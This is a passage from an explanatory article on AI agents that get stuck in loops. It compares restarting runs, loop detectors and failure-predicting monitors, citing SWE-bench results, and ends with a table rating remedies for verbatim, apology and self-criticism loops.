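An experiment with coding agents compared different kinds of restart directly. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to stop runs that looked likely to fail, then had the same model start again. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

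| Treatment of Qwen3.6-27B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No restart | 66.6% |
| Fresh start with nothing kept | 66.8% |
| Fresh start with access to the earlier code changes | 71.8% |

A fresh start alone brought almost no improvement. This doesn't rule out feedback as a cause, because at this setting the monitor was allowed to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and some of the restarts may have failed. Restarts could have rescued some runs and made others fail. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) similarly found that a fresh context changed how agents failed without raising their success rate.

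The gain from keeping the code changes shows that a complete restart discards useful work. The new run didn't include the old conversation, but the model could inspect the earlier changes and use or discard them. Wang and colleagues chose this method after noticing that long written summaries biased the new run toward the old one's faulty reasoning. A chat user could do something similar by copying the source material and any checked parts of the answer into a new chat, leaving out the apologies and failed attempts.

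Restarting can't remove a standing cause, because the new chat uses the same weights and usually the same request. Suppose "Unfortunately" appears in 85% of replies in the librarian's old chat and 60% in a new one. Three more attempts in the old chat have a 39% chance of producing at least one notice without the word, and three new chats have a 78% chance. If the rate is 60% in both, restarting makes no difference. If a memorized answer causes the flaw 99% of the time in any chat, three new chats have only a 3% chance of avoiding it at least once. In that case, the useful remedy is to change the request, supply the missing fact or use another model.

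### Detecting loops in agents

An agent may run unattended for hours, so the software around it has to control when it stops. Gumaan notes that agent frameworks include loop detectors and limits on the number of steps. A step limit stops any run that reaches it, even one that is making progress.

A detector that looks for repeated calls can act sooner, but it needs a definition of repetition. Gumaan counted exact repeats and also compared calls after putting their inputs in a standard order, so that reordered inputs wouldn't hide a repeat. Repeated calls aren't always a fault, since a coding agent should run the same test after every change. Chen, Singh and colleagues avoided some false alarms by counting a call as a repeat only when its result was also the same. Such a detector would still miss an agent that repeats a mistake with a slightly different call.

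Wang and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't require repetition and instead uses the task and the last eight steps to estimate whether a run will fail. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. The recent steps evidently contain warning signs beyond the length of the run, but those signs could come from feedback or from a hard problem.

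Detecting a loop also doesn't settle what to do next. A detector could have stopped Claude Mythos Preview long before its 847th attempt to use a broken tool, but the software would still have needed to alert someone who could repair the tool.

The table below compares the remedies. "Tested" means researchers have measured the remedy's effect on that kind of loop or a close substitute. "Argued" means there is reason to expect a benefit but no direct test. "Unlikely" means the remedy acts on something else.

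| Remedy | Verbatim loop | Apology loop | Escalating self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and n-gram blocking | Tested: fewer loops, but harm to text that must repeat | Unlikely if the wording changes | Unlikely until whole sentences repeat |
| Higher temperature | Tested: fewer loops | Tested on reasoning models: failed steps still return | Unlikely |
| Unlikelihood training | Tested: fewer loops | Unlikely | Unlikely |
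| Training on recoveries | Argued | Argued, from tests on single errors | Argued |
| Preference training on calm replies | Unlikely | Unlikely | Tested: rare afterward in Gemma 3 |
| Removing or replacing failed text | Tested: far fewer loops with LoopGuard | Tested on a small agent: a description helped, deletion made repeats more common | Tested: much less frustration in Gemma 3 |
| Starting a new chat | Argued | Argued for feedback, unlikely for a standing cause | Argued |
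| Detecting the loop and stopping | Tested as part of LoopGuard | Argued: saves time but leaves the flaw | Argued |
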